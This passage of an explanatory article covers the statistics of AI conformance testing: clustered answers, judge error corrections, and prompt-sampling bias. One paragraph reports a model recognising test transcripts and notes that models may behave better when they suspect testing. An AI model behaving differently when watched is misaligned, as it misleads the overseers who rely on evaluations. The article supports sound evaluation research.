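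These figures allow a rough estimate of $\rho$. Three independent verdicts on a prompt all agree with probability $1 - 3p_x(1-p_x)$, so the share of non-unanimous prompts divided by three estimates $\sigma_w^2$. For softened criticism that is $0.335/3 \approx 0.112$. The total variance, averaged over the four chatbots, is about 0.197, so $\rho$ is about 0.43. The same calculation gives 0.42 for validation, 0.55 for framing and 0.87 for siding with both parties. Three answers to a prompt therefore carried as much information as between 1.1 and 1.6 independent answers.

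Klem and Peters calculated that 796 observations per condition would give 80% power to distinguish a rate of 50% from one of 57%. The calculation assumed independent observations, although their design repeated prompts within the app and across both access modes. They acknowledge this and call the number an approximate benchmark. The assumption probably had little effect in their study, because they used 1,000 different prompts and grouped the answers by prompt in the analysis. It would matter much more if a team reached the planned number with 80 prompts per condition and ten answers to each. With $\rho = 0.5$ and different prompts in each condition, those 800 answers would give about as much information as 145 independent ones, and the power would be about 22%.

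Repeating a prompt is more useful when the answers to it vary a lot. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), differences between prompts explained 36% of the variance in originality, and randomness within a model explained 11%. For the quantity of output, the figures were 4% and 34%. Tests of a clause about length might therefore benefit more from repeated answers than tests of a clause about honesty.

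Repeated grades from one judge also cluster. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by the same model gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. OpenAI's suite sensibly reduces the five grades for each answer to a single median.

### Prompts from the same family

Different prompts can also form a cluster. If a tester writes one role-play and then changes details such as the names and the city, the chatbot will probably handle all the versions similarly. Kaur points out that red-team benchmarks often contain such families. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of prompts.

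The 520 safe answers on AdvBench put the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers at 0.57%. If the prompts came in families like these, the effective sample size would be about 153 and the limit would rise to roughly 1.9%. Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula is only a first approximation. When every answer is safe, the results also contain no variation from which to estimate $\rho$, so the tester has to take it from another test or assume a value.

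*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, is an extreme case. It has about 45 variant questions per rule, and answers to questions based on the same rule have a correlation of about 0.90, so the design effect is about 40. For a model that scores 75%, accounting for this correlation increases the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

Even tiny correlations matter when clusters are large. Kotawala grouped the questions of a general-knowledge benchmark into 14 subjects, with about 859 questions in each, and compared neighbouring models on a leaderboard. The median within-subject correlation of the differences between models was 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.88. One pair had a design effect of 31.5 because the gap between those two models came mostly from particular subjects.

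Testers have to decide what counts as a cluster. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends using the unit of randomisation, meaning whatever the tester drew independently. *SpecEval* derived its prompts from scenarios, so the scenario is a natural choice there. But if a test includes every clause in the specification, the clauses are not a sample, and the choice of clauses adds no sampling error. It would add some if the testers had picked 20 clauses at random to represent the whole document.

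*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats test items, wordings and repeated calls as separate sources of randomness. Testing five wordings of one request helps average out the effect of wording, but it doesn't replace testing five different requests.

### Standard errors for clustered data

Testers don't need to know $\rho$ in advance to calculate a correct standard error. Miller recommends a formula that estimates the effect of clustering from the verdicts themselves:

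$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_c d_c^2}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of verdicts. To get $d_c$, the tester subtracts the overall average from each verdict in cluster $c$ and adds up the results. The positive and negative deviations largely cancel out if the verdicts in a cluster are unrelated, but they add up and increase the standard error if the verdicts are alike. When every prompt has the same number of answers, the tester can get practically the same result more simply by averaging the verdicts for each prompt and treating the averages as the data. The example then has 20 observations, so readers are unlikely to mistake it for a test with 10,000.

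Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What forms a cluster | Textbook standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | Translations of one maths problem | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

A clustered standard error 3.05 times the naive one means a design effect of about 9.3. DROP and RACE-H both have several questions about each passage, but the correction is large for DROP and small for RACE-H, so testers should calculate it for each dataset.

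The clustered formula needs a reasonable number of clusters. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 2, 6, 20 and 60 clusters of five questions each, and found that in small tests the clustered intervals also contained the true rate too rarely. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters did well at every size. It had an advantage because its assumptions matched the process that generated the data, but that does not explain the formula's poor results in small tests.

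When the chatbot with two hard prompts in eleven is tested on 20 prompts, with 500 answers to each, the clustered 95% interval contains the true rate of 90% in slightly under 90% of tests. Most of the misses occur when the sample has at most one hard prompt, which happens in about 10% of tests. The chatbot then scores 97% or more, and the results vary so little between prompts that the formula gives too narrow an interval. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends a correction for small samples, which helps but provides no information about hard prompts missing from the sample.

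### Treating prompts as fixed

A psychologist who wants to know whether people remember nouns better than verbs might show 20 of each to a hundred participants. If the analysis treats the participants as a random sample but the words as fixed, its conclusion applies only to those 40 words, not to nouns and verbs in general. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* recounts that Coleman raised this problem in 1964, before Clark made it famous in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that, in extreme cases, standard tests found nonexistent effects at least ten times as often as they should.

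Westfall, Kenny and Judd showed in 2014 that, as the number of participants grows, power typically approaches a ceiling below 100%, and that the ceiling can be low when there are few stimuli. The same limit applies to repeated answers in a conformance test. In the chatbot example, collecting more answers cannot raise the power to detect a 3-point gap above about 10% with 20 prompts, 29% with 100 or 52% with 200. Reaching 80% takes at least 393 prompts. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* notes that, in brain imaging, most researchers would distrust a comparison of five highly variable people with five others, but many accept an equivalent comparison of stimuli.

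Comparing two systems on the same prompts raises the ceiling, because the ceiling then depends on how much the difference between the systems varies from prompt to prompt. The improvement may still be modest. If both systems have the variances in the example and their conformance rates on individual prompts correlate at 0.9, then 20 prompts with 500 answers from each system give about 29% power to detect a 3-point difference. A bootstrap for such a comparison should resample whole prompts, with all the answers from both systems, to keep the benefit of pairing.

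Sometimes the prompts in a test are the only ones of interest. A developer may have 20 prompts that caused complaints and want to know how often an updated chatbot still mishandles them. Differences between prompts then add no sampling error, so the standard error reflects only the randomness within prompts and is $\sqrt{0.045/10{,}000}$, or 0.2 points. The textbook value of 0.3 is slightly too large here. In Zhou and colleagues' programming test, intervals that treated all the runs as independent were about half as wide as they should have been for new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for the fixed set.

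The narrow interval is therefore right only for those 20 prompts. If the developer announces that its chatbot conforms 90% of the time, readers will assume the figure applies to the prompts that users send. Supporting that claim requires the wide interval and a representative sample of those prompts, which a list of complaints is not.

A claim about a single prompt requires many answers to that prompt. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, simulated audits that ask one model a question under two conditions and count the brands it recommends. With five answers per condition, the power to detect a large effect was only 0.15 to 0.19 with a rank test. Reaching 80% took 15 to 25 answers. The effect size was a Cliff's $\delta$ of 0.474, and for pass-or-fail verdicts Cliff's $\delta$ is simply the difference between the two rates, so "large" would mean 47 percentage points. (Brand counts aren't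 conformance verdicts, and Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product using the method. The September 2026 version also withdraws earlier results that came from synthetic data, and replaces the old power figures with this simulation.)

In the same paper, one or two answers were enough to tell combinations of model and question apart reliably, so five can be plenty for that purpose. Across 250 questions and three models, differences between these combinations accounted for 83.8% of the variance in brand counts. Five versions of a single gift question, however, differed so little that the data could not establish how many answers would be needed to tell them apart.

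### Dividing the budget between prompts and answers

If prompts are free, each should get one answer. These are some ways to spend 10,000 answers on the chatbot in the example:

| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Effective sample size | Standard error | Power for a 3-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 40 | 4.7 points | 10% |
| 100 | 100 | 198 | 2.1 points | 29% |
| 500 | 20 | 952 | 1.0 points | 87% |
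| 2,000 | 5 | 3,333 | 0.5 points | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.3 points | over 99.9% |

Good prompts usually aren't free, because somebody has to write them and check that they test the right clause. Let a prompt cost $c_p$ and an answer, including its grading, cost $c_a$. The total cost is $n(c_p + m c_a)$. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_a}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_a}}$$

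Zhou and colleagues use this formula too. If a prompt costs \$5, an answer costs 5 cents and $\rho$ is 0.5, the best number of answers per prompt is $\sqrt{100} = 10$. A budget of \$10,000 then pays for 1,818 prompts and gives a standard error of 0.52 points. With one answer per prompt, the same budget would pay for 1,980 prompts and give a standard error of 0.67 points. With 500 answers per prompt, it would pay for only 333 prompts and give a standard error of 1.16 points.

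Testers don't need to use exactly the optimal number of answers per prompt. In this example, five would give a standard error of 0.53 points, almost the same as ten. In the programming test, where $\rho$ was higher, repetition became worthwhile once a problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer, and five answers per problem were optimal only when a problem cost about 88 times as much.

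Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness in answers, unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. If success rates range evenly from 0 to 100%, a temperature of zero turns every prompt above 50% into a certain success and every prompt below 50% into a certain failure. The variance of a single answer stays at 1/4, but all of it now comes from differences between prompts, so repetition can't reduce it. A temperature of zero can also change the average. If success rates range evenly from one third to 100%, the true average is 67%, but the average measured at temperature zero is 75%.

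Because the best division depends on $\rho$, testers should estimate it before they commit most of the budget. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three answers per prompt. One answer per prompt is enough to calculate an interval for new prompts, but it can't distinguish a prompt that always fails from one that fails half the time.

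## Errors made by the judge

The sample sizes and intervals so far assume that every verdict is correct. But judges make mistakes, and collecting more verdicts does not correct them. When violations are rare, even a judge that is right about 98% of the time can make a system's violation rate look nearly three times as high as it is.

### From the true rate to the apparent rate

A judge's sensitivity, $s$, is the share of real violations that it flags. Its false-alarm rate, $f$, is the share of conforming answers that it flags by mistake. (Some papers treat a good answer as the "positive" result, so their "sensitivity" is $1-f$ here.) If the true violation rate is $v$, the apparent violation rate is

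$$a = s\,v + f\,(1-v)$$

Suppose a chatbot violates a clause in 1% of its answers, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are violations, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 conforming answers. The apparent violation rate is therefore 2.88%, and only 31% of the flagged answers are real violations.

When the judge's errors bias the measured violation rate, adding prompts only narrows the confidence interval around the biased rate. With 200 prompts, a typical 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 5.2%, which happens to include the true rate. With 10,000 prompts, it runs from about 2.6% to 3.2%. If the developer had promised at most 2% violations, the larger test would almost certainly fail a system whose true rate is half that limit.

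Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the judge's two kinds of error cancel out at only one true violation rate. In the notation used here, that rate is $f/(f+1-s)$, or 16.7% in the example. The judge overstates violations below that rate and understates them above it, so systems with low and high violation rates look more alike than they are. If an update halves the chatbot's true violation rate to 0.5%, the apparent rate falls only from 2.88% to 2.44%. Detecting that change would take about 16,500 prompts per version, compared with 3,679 with a perfect judge.

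Testers often describe a judge by how often it agrees with people, which can hide the problem. Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* gives typical agreement of 80–90% between model judges and human annotators, and about 90% between the annotators themselves. The judge in the example is correct on 97.9% of answers, which is higher than both figures but lower than the 99% it would get by passing every answer.

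### How real judges go wrong

The direction of the error depends on the judge. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, compared four model judges with human labels and found that Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed more violations than they wrongly flagged, while ChatGPT did the opposite.

A judge's error rates can also differ between clauses. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents with memory, checked one judge on 855 pairs of prompts and answers. For breaches of confidentiality, the judge caught 61 of 62 violations but flagged 95 of the 793 acceptable answers, a false-alarm rate of 12%. For unauthorised actions, it caught 55 of 64 violations and had a false-alarm rate of 3.3%. Using the judge's average error rates to correct the measured violation rate for either clause would give the wrong answer.

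A judge that misses most violations is more dangerous than one that flags too many. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If a judge has a sensitivity of 20% and raises no false alarms, a system that violates a clause 8% of the time would have an apparent violation rate of 1.6% and would meet a 2% limit.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that at MagicSchool, which makes AI products for schools, only 24 of 4,002 flags on a set of test cases were real failures. In another incident, a vendor upgraded the model behind one judge, and the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day. When a judge changes while a team is tracking conformance over time, having the new judge grade some old answers can show whether the judge, rather than the product,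 caused a shift in the results.

MagicSchool's team then chose a suitable judge model for each type of failure, softened the rubrics, and for many failure types required several runs of the judge to agree before flagging an answer. That left 88 flags, 43 of them real. The judges also caught all 570 severe failures the team had created as a check, but these were deliberately blatant, so the result is little evidence of how well the judges catch subtle ones. Under some of the softened rubrics, the judge also had to pass anything that was a judgement call. This makes sense for a team looking for bugs to fix, but in a conformance test it would change the clause being tested.

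### Correcting the rate

If the judge's error rates are known, a tester can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$v = \frac{a-f}{s-f}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example it gives $(0.0288-0.02)/(0.90-0.02) = 0.01$, the right answer. Unfortunately the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

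| Assumed false-alarm rate | Corrected violation rate |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 2.5% | 0.4% |
| 3.0% | −0.1% |

The last value is impossible, so the tester can at least see that something is wrong. Errors in the assumed sensitivity matter much less here. Assuming 80% instead of 90% changes the corrected rate only to 1.1%.

To fix the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, people would have to label

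$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98}{0.005^2} \approx 3{,}000$$

conforming answers. But anyone with 3,000 human labels from a random sample of answers could simply count the violations. That would give the true rate to within about 0.36 points, while the corrected rate would have a margin of error of about 0.58 points even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for when the Rogan–Gladen correction estimates the violation rate more precisely than human labels alone. By this formula, a judge that is right 95% of the time on both violating and compliant answers helps only if the true violation rate is between about 6% and 94%. Even a judge that is right 99% of the time helps only if the rate is above about 1%. The correction is therefore usually a poor use of human labels for clauses that systems almost always follow.

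*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest. If 0.1% of content breaks a policy, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags wrong. The Pinterest team therefore designs its prompts mainly to avoid false alarms. As a rule of thumb, it applies the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, whereas in the chatbot example the false-alarm rate is more than two thirds of the measured rate.

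A correction also doesn't help when the judge flags nothing. If $a$ and $f$ are both zero, the formula gives a violation rate of zero whatever the judge's sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* concludes that such a result puts no limit on the true rate without independent human data.

For pass/fail decisions, *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes how to correct the threshold instead of the rate. If the limit on violations is 2%, a system exactly at the limit would have an apparent rate of $0.02 + 0.88 \times 0.02 = 3.76\%$ under the example judge. The tester sets the threshold below 3.76% to allow for sampling error in the verdicts and in the judge's estimated error rates. With 10,000 verdicts and 3,000 human labels, the threshold would be about 3.2%, so the chatbot with an apparent rate of 2.88% would correctly pass.

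### Prediction-powered inference

Newer methods correct the judge's average error without estimating its sensitivity and false-alarm rate separately. In prediction-powered inference, people label a random sample of the answers and the judge grades all of them. The tester compares the two violation rates on the labelled sample and subtracts the difference from the judge's rate on the rest:

$$\hat v = \hat a - (\hat a_L - \hat v_L)$$

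Here $\hat a$ is the fraction of unlabelled answers that the judge flags, $\hat a_L$ is the fraction it flags in the labelled sample, and $\hat v_L$ is the fraction of that sample that people label as violations. Suppose the judge flags 2.88% of the unlabelled answers. Among 3,000 labelled answers, the judge flags 87 and people find 31 violations. The judge's rate on the labelled sample is 1.87 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 1.01%.

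A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

$$\hat v = \hat v_L + \lambda\,(\hat a - \hat a_L)$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the human ones. In the example it is about 0.31. These are the approximate margins of error with 3,000 human labels and a very large number of verdicts from the judge:

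| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.58 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 0.51 points |
| Human labels alone | 0.36 points |
| PPI++ | 0.30 points |

Human labels alone would need about 4,130 answers to match PPI++, so the judge saves a little over a quarter of the labelling. If the true violation rate were 20%, the same judge would save almost 80%. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) provides a framework for planning the number of labels, but still treats expert ratings as the standard in areas such as safety.

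Choosing which answers people label can be more efficient. In a test with 10,000 answers, people could check all 288 that the judge flagged and a random 2,712 of the others. The tester would count the real violations among the flagged answers and use the random sample to estimate how many the judge missed. This also takes 3,000 labels, but reduces the margin of error to about 0.22 points.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested these corrections on human votes between pairs of chatbots, using about 40 to 50 labelled votes per pair. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. Without correction, the interval almost never contained the true rate for three of the six combinations of judge and chatbot pair.

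Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan–Gladen, because prediction-powered inference can be biased when the violation rate differs between the labelled sample and the test. Rogan–Gladen avoids this bias as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Testers can also avoid it by drawing the labelled answers at random from the test.

The assumption that a judge's error rates stay the same often fails when testers compare systems. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a judge grade two models' answers to biology questions. The judge's $s-f$ was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for Gemma 3, which is close to guessing. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded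 zero. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when those rates are poor or differ between models.

### How OpenAI checks its judge

For each prompt in OpenAI's Model Spec suite, the researchers wrote hypothetical answers, and people labelled them as compliant or non-compliant. The judge graded the same answers using the prompt's rubric. When a grade differed from the human label, someone investigated whether the rubric was wrong, the judge had misread it, or the person had mislabelled the answer. Human mistakes are easy to overlook because most corrections for judge error treat human labels as the truth.

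Testing a rubric on hypothetical answers is a good way to find bad rubrics. It is less useful for estimating error rates, because hypothetical answers may be easier to classify than real ones, and a rubric that researchers have revised using a set of answers will do well on that set. Guo and Wolfe do not give a sensitivity or a false-alarm rate in their announcement. If their judge were as accurate as the one in the example, the correction would change GPT-5 Thinking's failure rate only from 11% to about 10%, and GPT-4o's from 28% to about 30%. The same judge would be far too inaccurate to measure the failure rate on a clause that a model violates 1% of the time.

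Taking the median of five grades protects against random errors. If each grade independently had a 20% chance of falling on the wrong side of the cut-off, the median would do so only about 6% of the time. But if the judge misunderstands the clause, all five grades will probably be wrong in the same way.

*ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, first counts the violations that a program can verify and has a model judge only the remaining cases. Because the judge flags too many of these as violations, it also calculates a corrected rate, which it presents as a sensitivity analysis beside the uncorrected estimate. This seems sensible when the judge's error rates come from a small audit.

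### When the clause does not settle the answer

All these corrections assume that each answer either conforms or doesn't, and that careful people can tell which. Some clauses are clear enough for this, such as OpenAI's 2025 rule that asked for refusals to give a brief apology and a brief statement of inability to help, usually in one sentence. In an example from *SpecEval*, all the judges agreed that GPT-4.1's short refusal complied and that longer ones from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not.

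Judges can also agree because a clause is badly worded, as when they failed every selected model for explaining how to perform CPR. Explaining CPR meets the clause's first request, to try to prevent imminent harm, but not its later request for generic advice. A different judge or a statistical correction wouldn't help, because people who read the clause literally would give the same verdict. The developer has to decide what the clause was meant to require and rewrite it.

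Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic and other organisations, looked for such problems deliberately in a much larger study, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and used pairs of these values to generate over 300,000 queries in which a model would struggle to satisfy both. For example, a user wants a thrilling story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. Twelve models answered the queries, and their answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of them.

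The researchers then had three models judge 5,000 answers from OpenAI models against the whole Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of the answers, or 72.3% on average. Judges who flagged answers at random at these rates would agree about 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement:

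$$\kappa = \frac{0.723 - 0.520}{1 - 0.520} \approx 0.42$$

The pairwise disagreements imply that the three judges split on about 42% of the answers. If every answer has a correct verdict, at least one judge is wrong in each split, so their average error rate is at least 14%.

That assumption is doubtful for many of these answers. One user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model declined. Citing real passages of the Model Spec, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged this compliant because the assistant may push back politely, as a conscientious employee would, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged it a violation because users may have their own material transformed. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to different interpretations rather than oversights, and found that no judge was consistently the strictest.

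The stress test also found contradictions in the Model Spec. When a request could be dangerous but might have a legitimate research use, helping could break the safety rules, while refusing could break the instruction to "assume best intentions". A model may then have no fully compliant answer. The researchers looked for such cases by counting the queries on which all five OpenAI models failed. By majority vote of the judges, this happened on 9.7% of the queries where the models' answers differed most and 0.7% of those where they differed least. Changing the rule so that one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer raised the first figure fivefold, to 49.4%.

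These rates don't apply to everyday use, because the researchers designed the queries to create conflicts. They also tested a 2025 edition of the Model Spec, which OpenAI has since reorganised. The team says in a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that differences in training may explain some of the divergence between models.

More human labels don't solve the problem if people also interpret the clause differently. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, note that raters who must choose "yes" or "no" can't record that both answers are reasonable. They propose letting raters select every reasonable option. In their test on toxic comments, the usual method, which selects a judge by its agreement with forced choices, led to one that performed 34% worse than the judge selected by their approach. They also warn that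 forced choices can undermine prediction-powered inference, which depends on human ratings.

A conformance test could separately report answers whose conformance is unclear. Suppose raters find that 900 of 1,000 answers clearly conform, 30 clearly violate the clause, and 70 could reasonably count as either. The conformance rate in the sample is then between 90% and 97%, depending on how one reads the clause. The developer can narrow that range only by making the clause clearer.

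## How the choice of prompts changes the measured rate

Even with a clear clause and a judge who makes no mistakes, the measured rate depends on the prompts. Suppose everyday prompts make up 98% of a chatbot's traffic, and it conforms on 99.5% of them. The other 2% are hard prompts, on which it conforms 70% of the time. Its conformance rate across all traffic is

$$0.98 \times 99.5\% + 0.02 \times 70\% = 98.9\%$$

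A test with equal numbers of everyday and hard prompts gives a very different answer:

$$\frac{99.5\% + 70\%}{2} = 84.8\%$$

Both figures are correct, but only the first describes what users experience. A larger test makes each figure more precise but doesn't narrow the gap between them. With 200 prompts, the margins of error are about 1.4 points for the first and 4.5 for the second. With 10,000 prompts, they shrink to 0.2 and 0.6 points, but the rates are still 14 points apart.

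The mix of prompts can even change which of two systems looks better. A second system that conforms on 99% of everyday prompts and 80% of hard ones would have a rate of 98.6% in traffic, slightly below the first system's. On the half-and-half test, it would score almost five percentage points higher than the first.

Real differences can be far larger than this. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced prohibited content in ChatGPT traffic. They also give its failure rate on "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that OpenAI selected because they had previously led models to misbehave:

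| Category | Failures per 100,000 answers in traffic | Failure rate on Challenging Prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 6.7% | about 60 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 21.0% | about 330 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 16.9% | about 1,200 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 0.0% | none |

No single factor converts failure rates on the hard prompts into rates in traffic. Sexual content was the most common of the nine prohibited types in traffic, but harassment and violence had higher failure rates on the hard prompts. GPT-5.4 also sometimes helped real users with non-violent wrongdoing, although it had no failures on the hard prompts for that category.

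### How testers choose prompts

When people write the prompts, the rate measures how a system handles the cases they thought of. Each of the 596 prompts in OpenAI's Model Spec suite counts for 0.17% of the score, regardless of how often, if ever, users send something similar. This is why Guo and Wolfe warn about the suite's absolute scores.

Prompts written for a test also tend to look like test prompts. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from real use or from a test. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with only 5.4% of real conversations. It recognised the tests mostly from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its measured conformance rate will be too high even if the test covers every topic in the right proportion.

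A language model can write many more prompts than people can. But it usually starts from the clause being tested, so nearly all its prompts concern that clause, while few real conversations do. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 includes a sincere question about whether the chatbot is human, and the chatbot falsely claims to be human in 5% of those conversations. The violation rate is 5% among the relevant conversations but only 5 in 100,000 among all conversations. Both rates are useful if the tester says which one the test estimates.

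The rule for choosing among generated prompts can also partly determine the measured rate. *SpecEval* describes its rule in two ways. According to the main text, the researchers chose 20 prompts per statement, spread evenly across the judge's scores of 1 to 5 for GPT-4.1's answers, which would mean four prompts for each score. If a score of 4 or 5 counts as conforming, GPT-4.1 conforms on 8 of the 20 prompts, or 40%, regardless of how well it did on the full set of generated prompts.

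The rule can't have fixed the rate completely, because GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's specification. Some statements may have had too few bad answers to fill the quota, and the final judges gave a yes or no instead of a score from 1 to 5.

The algorithm in the appendix of *SpecEval* selects more strongly for low-scoring prompts. It accepts prompts on which GPT-4.1 scored 1 or 2 until it has 20, and fills any remaining places with the lowest-scoring of the others. Suppose a search tries 300 prompts for a statement and GPT-4.1 violates it on three of them, or 1%. All three enter the final set of 20, so the measured violation rate is 15%. If the search tries 600 prompts and finds six violations, the measured rate is 30%, although GPT-4.1 still violates the statement on only 1% of the prompts tried.

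Choosing prompts based on GPT-4.1's answers may also put that model at a disadvantage against others, which don't necessarily do badly on the same prompts. This could partly explain Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in the audit, 0.816 to 0.759.

Adversarial search deliberately looks for failures. The resulting rate describes how a system fares against one search method with one budget, and a better search would raise the violation rate. (Searches that adapt to earlier answers raise further statistical problems.)

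A random sample of real traffic is the only one of these methods that directly estimates how often users encounter a violation. The tester still has to choose a unit, such as the turn or the conversation. Williams and colleagues sampled individual user turns, so a long conversation was more likely to be selected than a short one. If a chatbot violates a clause in 0.1% of its answers, independently each time, about 2% of 20-turn conversations contain at least one violation.

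### A million prompts can be worth forty

Real conversations can give a badly wrong rate if they aren't a random sample. A developer might have only conversations that users agreed to share, and users may be less willing to share the embarrassing ones. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) derived an exact formula for the resulting error.

Let $N$ be the number of prompts in the population and $n$ the number in the sample, so that the sampled fraction is $f = n/N$. For each prompt in the population, let $Y$ be 1 if the answer violates the clause and 0 if it conforms. Let $R$ be 1 if the prompt enters the sample and 0 if it doesn't. With averages $E$ over the whole population, the violation rate in the sample is $E[RY]/E[R]$, and the true rate is $E[Y]$. The error is the difference:

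$$\frac{E[RY]}{E[R]} - E[Y] = \frac{E[RY]-E[R]\,E[Y]}{E[R]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,Y)}{f}$$

A covariance is a correlation $\rho$ times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, because $R$ is always 0 or 1 and has mean $f$. Substituting this gives

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_Y$$

Meng calls $\rho$ the data defect correlation. It is negative if prompts that cause violations are less likely than others to enter the sample. The square root depends on the fraction of the population that the tester sampled, and $\sigma_Y$ measures how much the verdicts vary.

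Suppose a developer collects a million prompts from a population of a billion, the true violation rate is 5%, and $\rho$ is −0.005. Then

$$\text{error} = -0.005 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.999}{0.001}} \times \sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95} \approx -0.034$$

The measured violation rate is about 1.6%, less than a third of the true rate of 5%. The textbook 95% interval runs from 1.53% to 1.58%, so the developer will be very confident in an estimate that is far too low.

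The effective sample size is the number of randomly drawn prompts that would typically produce an error this large. (Unlike the effective sample size for repeated answers, it now has to account for bias.) Setting $\sigma_Y^2/n_{\text{eff}}$ equal to the squared error gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{1}{\rho^2} = \frac{0.001}{0.999}\times\frac{1}{0.005^2} \approx 40$$

Although small, a correlation of −0.005 represents strong selection in this example, with prompts that get conforming answers 3.3 times as likely to enter the sample as prompts that get violations. Even if the sample contained no violations, the correlation would be only about −0.007. Weaker selection also greatly reduces the effective sample size. If prompts with violations are just 7% less likely to enter the sample than prompts with conforming answers, $\rho$ is about −0.0005 and the million prompts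 are as informative as a random sample of about 4,000.

Collecting more prompts through the same channel doesn't make the measured rate more accurate. With ten million prompts and the same preference for conforming answers, the measured rate would still be 1.6%. The sampled fraction would be larger, but the correlation would also be larger in magnitude, at about −0.016, and the two changes would cancel out.

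Random sampling prevents the problem because it makes selection independent of the verdict. For a simple random sample from a billion prompts, the data defect correlation is typically around 0.00003 and is as likely to be positive as negative. In any other sample, the tester can't estimate the correlation from the sampled prompts alone, because they contain no information about the prompts left out. The clustered standard errors and judge corrections in earlier sections can't detect this bias either.

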